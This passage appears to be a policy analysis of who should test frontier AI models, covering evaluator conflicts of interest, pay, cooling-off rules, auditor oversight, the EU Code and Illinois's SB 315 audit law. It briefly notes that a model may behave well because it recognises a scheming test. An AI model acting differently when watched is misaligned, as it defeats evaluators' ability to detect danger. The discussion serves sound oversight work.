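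An employer can judge the quality of a new jailbreak much more easily than that of an overall risk assessment. The hope of a lab job is therefore more likely to improve evaluators' search for specific faults than their overall risk ratings. No study has yet tested this on AI evaluators.

### Keeping a stake in the old employer

Evaluators that hire former lab employees can gain experience that is very hard to find elsewhere. Benton would understand Anthropic's safety work better than almost any other outsider. But if METR assigned him to evaluate Anthropic, he would be judging former colleagues and perhaps his own earlier work.

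Some former employees also keep their shares, which creates a conflict of interest that grows with the importance of the finding. For most evaluations, the direct financial effect is tiny. If an evaluator owns $2 million in shares and a critical report lowers the company's value by 1%, the evaluator loses $20,000. But a finding that forces the company to withdraw its main model and lowers its value by 20% would cost the same person $400,000, about a year's pay at METR.

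Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce real or apparent conflicts with METR's work. She has also disclosed that when she left OpenAI she signed a general release containing a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. She later understood from legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Even an unenforceable clause can discourage criticism from someone who doesn't have a lawyer or can't afford legal advice.

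Promising to give the shares to charity removes most of the personal gain, but some conflict remains because the charity receives more if the company does well. This matters because many employees in the field plan to donate large amounts to causes they care about deeply.

METR's ban on lab money extends to donations from the labs' employees. It also promises to reduce its staff's conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the ones that remain. Readers can learn from a disclosure that a conflict exists, but they still have to guess whether it affected the conclusion.

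### Paying evaluators more

Raising salaries is the simplest way to narrow the gap, but each extra recruit costs more than their own salary. In the illustration, an evaluator that makes offers to 100 researchers hires nine at $250,000, for $2.25 million a year. At $400,000 it hires 34, for $13.6 million a year. The 25 extra people cost $11.35 million, or about $454,000 each, because the evaluator must also pay the higher salary to the nine who would have come for $250,000.

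That may still be good value. But labs can raise pay in response, and if a lab raised its package from $600,000 to $900,000, the outside share would fall from 34% to 11%. Evaluators cannot outbid companies that pay partly in their own rapidly appreciating stock.

If the number of qualified people stays the same, an evaluator that raises pay also draws staff from other evaluators. METR's website now lists Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt among its technical staff. His expertise may be more useful at METR, but the number of outside researchers hasn't changed. UK AISI and CAISI are most at risk of losing people this way because their pay scales are far below METR's. Raising salaries at these public bodies would do more to prevent those losses than another raise at METR.

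### Secondments

Labs could lend experienced researchers to evaluators for a fixed period, an arrangement called secondment. This would ease the shortage quickly and cost the evaluators little. The researchers would keep their lab salaries and shares, however, and would expect to return. They could safely explain how training systems work or help build testing software, but they shouldn't decide whether their own lab's models are safe, or see a competitor's secrets.

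Sending people from evaluators to labs creates fewer problems as long as the evaluator keeps paying them. For example, METR's incident investigators will work inside a lab with one to four colleagues, then return to METR to develop their methods. They get some of the experience that makes lab jobs attractive without becoming lab employees. Universities and government agencies could also lend specialists, who would have no lab to return to.

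### Cooling-off periods and look-back reviews

Cooling-off periods make an evaluator wait before joining a lab. American law bars a senior bank examiner from working for a bank within a year after serving as its lead examiner. Since Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, the same rule would be a natural minimum for them. OpenAI's embedded assessments already have cooling-off protocols.

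Such a rule makes outside work somewhat less attractive. If an evaluator has a 30% chance of moving to a lab after three years, and a one-year delay would cost $200,000, the expected cost is $60,000, or $20,000 a year. In the model, this lowers the value of a $400,000 job to about $380,000 and the share who take it from 34% to 30%. A ban on joining any lab would cost evaluators more than a ban on joining one they had recently examined, and the narrower ban covers the case in which credit analysts and patent examiners were too lenient.

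A cooling-off period starts too late to stop an evaluator from softening a report while negotiating a job with the lab. The evaluator should therefore step aside as soon as negotiations begin. This rule is stricter than the disclosure METR relied on in its November assessment of Anthropic.

Rating agencies must also conduct look-back reviews. When an analyst leaves for a company they helped rate, the agency must check whether the conflict of interest influenced those ratings and revise them if necessary. An evaluator could do the same whenever an employee joined a lab within a year of testing its models. These reviews would cost little because such moves are rare, and they wouldn't restrict anyone's career. They would work best if the evaluator had kept its transcripts and early drafts.

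### Selling the shares

Divestment, as in Barnes' case, removes a financial conflict completely. It is harder for former employees of private companies, who often can't sell their shares freely. They could stay out of evaluations of their old employer until they can sell. A stock market listing would make selling easier, and IBTimes UK reported in May that OpenAI was preparing to file for one. A former employee might also hesitate to sell while the company's value is still rising quickly, and an evaluator that requires divestment will lose some applicants.

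A lab could solve the problem earlier by paying its safety researchers entirely in cash. Those researchers would have no stake in the success of the models they test and no unvested shares to lose if they moved to an evaluator. But the lab would have to replace the equity with a very large salary, so a researcher who left would still face the same pay cut.

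## Proposals for who should do the testing

Outside evaluators would benefit from better pay and stricter conflict-of-interest rules, but people still disagree about how much of the testing outsiders should do. The labs' industry body wants labs to keep leading the testing. Other proposals would give more of the work to licensed auditors, government institutes or rival labs, or divide it by type of test. The EU and several American states have begun to make their own rules about who does the testing.

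### Labs lead, outsiders supplement

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the labs, holds that outside assessments can complement a lab's internal safety work but can't replace it. It gives outsiders three possible jobs:

- **Confirmation:** checking that the lab ran its tests properly and that the results support its conclusions
- **Robustness:** testing the lab's safety claims with different methods, which the outsiders choose
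- **Supplementation:** providing expertise or staff that the lab lacks

The best argument for this arrangement is that a lab's own staff know the model and how they built it, while few outside groups can test rigorously and securely. The Forum also notes that no technical standards exist for testing dangerous capabilities, so outside results are hard to compare. It suggests that light confirmation of the lab's results may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, but that outsiders should run their own tests as a model gets close.

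The main objection is that the lab has a conflict of interest, since it profits from the release and, under this plan, decides when outsiders test the model and how thoroughly. Even an honest lab could miss dangerous models, because it relies on its own tests to judge how close a model is to the threshold. Suppose those tests fail to flag 20 out of 100 dangerous models, and a thorough outside test would catch 80% of the ones the lab missed. Four dangerous models would get through if outsiders thoroughly tested every model, but all 20 would if they thoroughly tested only the models the lab flagged.

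The Forum suggests that outsiders repeat the lab's tests, which can reveal coding errors, biased scoring or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. It recommends concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. But a badly designed test that makes a dangerous model look harmless produces none of these warning signs, so outsiders would also need to recheck some reassuring results and choose which ones themselves.

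### Dividing the work by type of test

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, argue that the right developer depends on the test. They compare four arrangements: a government institute develops the test alone, the institute works with contractors, independent groups develop it with grants, or the lab develops it. They focus mainly on who designs a test rather than who runs it, but note that the two jobs overlap, because running a test often requires knowing how it was made, and designing one may require the same access to the model as running it.

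Their summary mentions nine criteria, but the detailed list has only eight, four about the risk and four about the method. One of their examples is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The table compares a classified test of that kind with a routine check of whether a chatbot flatters its users, which is not one of their examples.

| Criterion | Classified biology test | Routine flattery test |
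|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Rare weapons knowledge | Modest |
| Sensitive information | Needs security clearances | None |
| Urgency | High if no adequate test exists | Lower, since tests exist |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Strongest in government, because the public would suffer | Mixed, because flattery may please customers |
| Access to the model | Deep | Ordinary queries |
| Cost | High | Low |
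| Skill in the method | Advanced elicitation | Standard prompts and grading |
| Ease of checking the test | Low, because few people may see it | High if the lab publishes it |
| **Best developer** | **Government institute** | **Lab, with outsiders rerunning the test** |

Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is capable of developing the test, then which of those candidates is most suitable. They judge suitability by speed, independence and whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work. A lab could reasonably write the flattery test despite its commercial interest, because anyone with access to the chatbot could run the published prompts and check the scores.

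The criteria can conflict, and they have no fixed weights. If a danger is urgent, whoever can write the test fastest should do it, and that will often be the lab. If the harm would fall mainly on the public, the government should have a larger role. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every case, and that some of the criteria depend on research nobody has done yet.

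Behaviour tests also differ greatly in the access and independence they require. A test for scheming may look like the flattery test, but the stakes are much higher, and the model may behave well because it recognises the test. Testing for scheming would therefore need deep access and an independent tester. It would be a mistake to treat all behaviour tests as routine and leave them to the labs.

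One answer to these conflicts is to have several groups test for the same danger. To study whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments fund several independent groups and perhaps also require labs to develop tests that others can verify. Using several groups costs more and requires more specialists, but a mistake by one group is less likely to go unnoticed.

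### Licensed auditors and an overseer

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both nonprofit and commercial, to examine the whole company, and a specialist body to oversee the auditors. They base this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit public companies.

The AI version would be a nonprofit with government authority. It would set standards, license auditors and inspect their work, and it could fine them or take away their licences. A government would have final approval of the standards. The nonprofit could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete for staff. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, like the back-checks in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

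This plan addresses more of the known problems than the others. Standard contracts would make it harder for a lab to shop around for a lenient auditor. Lead auditors could not own shares in the lab they audit, and they might have to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. Former lab employees could still work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, so the field would keep their knowledge.

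Some rules from accounting would be hard to copy, though. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord would get at least a sixth of its fees (about 17%) from one of them, which is over even the looser limit. To stay under 15%, it would need at least seven clients of similar size, or other kinds of business, which can create conflicts of their own.

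The most common objection is that auditors may check that a lab has the right documents without finding out whether its models are safe, and that labs may learn to satisfy the auditors' checklist. AI also changes within months, while standards often take years to update. Brundage and colleagues answer that the overseer should set broad, lasting goals and let auditors choose and change their methods. But looser rules also make it easier for auditors to do less than they should, so the plan depends on good inspections.

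PCAOB inspections have exposed inadequate audits, but two decades of oversight have not eliminated them. Inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Insufficient evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, but without inspections the public would probably not have learned about these failings.

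An overseer can also become too close to the firms it inspects. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB was about to inspect. Its staff then rechecked their work on some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Brundage and colleagues propose reducing this risk by filling much of the overseer's board with people from outside both industries and requiring cooling-off periods.

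The plan would also need far more auditors than exist today. Brundage and colleagues propose licences at several levels, with special qualifications in fields such as biosecurity, and training for academics who already have many of the technical skills. Unlicensed specialists could still do technical work under a licensed auditor. This is the most practical answer to the shortage among the proposals, because universities employ many people who have never worked for a lab. But training will take time, and requiring too many audits before there are enough auditors would encourage careless ones.

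### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need a lab's fees, and its staff can use secret information about weapons. The EU once considered giving this role to its own officials. Under the first draft of the EU Code, labs would have arranged for bodies "such as" the EU's AI Office and suitable third parties to test models independently before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final Code lets each lab choose its evaluator.

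The strongest objection to government testing is political control. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome a finding that the country's leading model is dangerous, and it can replace an institute's leaders or change its priorities. The British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, though that doesn't prove the tests became weaker. UK AISI's later findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were unflattering to OpenAI, but OpenAI is American, so those findings are weak evidence of how a government would treat a lab in its own country.

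If several countries' institutes tested the same model, it would be harder for one government to bury a result. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) lists France, Canada, Japan and Singapore among the countries with institutes. These institutes could test separately and compare findings, provided the lab gave them all access. In 2024 the British and American institutes relied on companies' voluntary commitments, so a lab could refuse access without breaking the law.

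An overseer backed by one government can be controlled by that government. The US Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors, and removed its chairman in 2021. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the board members of an AI overseer. This would protect the overseer from control by any one government, but American politicians may not accept foreign influence over who audits American companies.

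Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes could also act as brokers, negotiating access for independent groups. Those groups would then depend less on the labs' goodwill, and an institute would need fewer specialists than if it ran every test itself.

### Rival labs

Elon Musk's plan for rival labs to test each other's models before release has a clear advantage over the other proposals because the labs already employ the people who know how to do it, so nobody would have to train a new profession.

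Labs that regularly test each other may collude, because both can benefit from mild reports. An independent body could make collusion harder by arranging the labs in a random circle, with each lab testing the next. With three or more labs, no lab would test its own tester. The same body could collect the raw results before either lab saw a draft report.

This would remove the simplest form of retaliation, but labs could still retaliate when they meet again in later rounds. Labs would also still be reluctant to show unreleased models to competitors. Peer testing could therefore work well as an extra check on public models, but it is unlikely to replace testers who can see a lab's private systems.

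### The EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter has the most detailed existing rules on outside testing, but the code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page. Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

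**Who must be tested.** Labs that sign the Code must test their models themselves and have outsiders test them too, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similar to, or safer than, an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the lab must have no reason to think it is more dangerous. The second applies if a lab makes a reasonable early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find a qualified evaluator. The lab must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

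The shortage of evaluators makes the second exception important, because the fewer evaluators there are, the more easily a lab can satisfy the Code without using one. If the lab completed the rest of the assessment and found the risk acceptable, a model assessed without an outside evaluator could later count as a safe reference for another model, and outsiders might then test neither model.

The lab chooses the evaluators, who must have experience in the relevant risk and good security, and must agree to protect confidential information. They must also be financially and operationally independent of the lab and free to reach their own conclusions.

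Under the Code, evaluators should have access to a model's activations, gradients and chain of thought, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, and enough computing power and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Labs may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

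The words "as appropriate" qualify much of this, which is why Charnock and colleagues tried to define levels of access. Anthropic signed the Code but gave METR only ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. This wasn't necessarily a breach, because the Code lets the time vary and doesn't require the same terms for every evaluator.

The Code doesn't specify who pays the evaluator. A lab can presumably pay a fee, but an evaluator that couldn't operate without that fee would not count as independent.

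The lab sends the AI Office a detailed report on the model, including any available reports from outside evaluators, but the public may get only a summary.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois went further than any other American state on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had encouraged lawmakers to follow the California and New York laws and so create a de facto national standard.

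The audit requirement covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before it applies.

The lab hires a competent outside auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, for example, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, but this rule would not stop it from auditing OpenAI. It is less clear whether the rule would bar a firm like Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because their joint business group might not give either company a stake in the other.

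The lab must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the lab publishes under the law. The lab may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

Illinois lets the lab pay its auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This bans the crudest incentive, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors, the system that produced such inaccurate reports in Gujarat.

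The law requires the lab to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The lab must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. This is better than the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, which didn't let evaluators independently disclose redactions. But the law lets the lab redact the report itself and gives the auditor no separate right to publish.

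The biggest limitation is that the auditor checks only whether the lab has published a safety framework, followed it, reported on its models and met the other requirements in that part of the law. The framework must explain how the lab uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the lab must say how far they were involved with each new model, but the law sets no minimum for that involvement. A lab with a weak framework could follow it fully and get a clean audit without any outsider testing a model.

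The audit would still be valuable. The law firm Akerman noted in June that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that companies were following their own frameworks. Illinois also requires labs to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which matters after the Hugging Face attack.

Illinois requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found that no sufficiently detailed standards for auditing frontier AI were generally accepted. Illinois also does not create an overseer to inspect auditors. Two auditors could therefore apply very different standards to similar labs.

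Illinois's AI safety law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine for skipping an audit might be no larger than the cost of doing it. Repeated fines and bad publicity would probably give a lab a stronger reason to comply.

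The requirement could also change before most people have seen a report. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets equivalent or stricter rules, including independent audits, the state can let labs comply with the federal rules instead. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws.

### California, New York and the White House accord

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither requires an annual outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The RAISE Act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as Illinois, but it covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing. Because the RAISE Act doesn't require audits, labs and evaluators are left to negotiate access, payment and publication.

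California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certified model would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This could give a lab a strong financial reason to let outsiders evaluate its models, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

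The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required people who audited AI systems under a state law to enrol with a state agency, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. It would not have ordered any lab to undergo an audit, so its effect would have depended on other laws. Later versions of both bills may differ.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for its six signatories to get independent evaluation but doesn't specify who should do it, what access evaluators should have, who should pay them or what they may publish. A company could comply with anything from an evaluation with near-employee access, like METR's at Anthropic, to a short test by a firm chosen for its leniency. Since the accord is voluntary, nobody can fine a company that skips independent evaluation.

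### Which weaknesses the rules address

| Rule | Access | Payment | Publication | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Detailed list and about 20 business days, but much is "as appropriate" | Bars financial dependence; lab chooses the evaluator | Reports go to the AI Office; the public may see a summary | Lets a lab proceed if it can't find an evaluator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Documents needed to check compliance; no required model tests | Bars financial interests and fees tied to results; lab chooses and can pay | Redacted report within 30 days, with reasons for cuts | Requires competence but creates no licence or training |
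| New York RAISE Act | No audit access | Not addressed | Lab publishes its own safety plan | Not addressed |
| White House accord | No terms | No terms | No terms | No terms |

SB 813 would mainly have given labs a reason to seek outside certification. AB 1405 would have made auditors easier to hold to account, but enrolling auditors doesn't train new ones or give them better access to labs.

The EU Code gives outsiders more access to the model, while the Illinois rules require a lab to show whether it follows its own procedures and to publish more of the result. A lab subject to both would be checked much better than under either alone, but it would still choose who checks it.

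Neither does much about the shortage of staff. An auditor in Illinois must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could meet that condition by hiring a few specialists away from existing evaluators.
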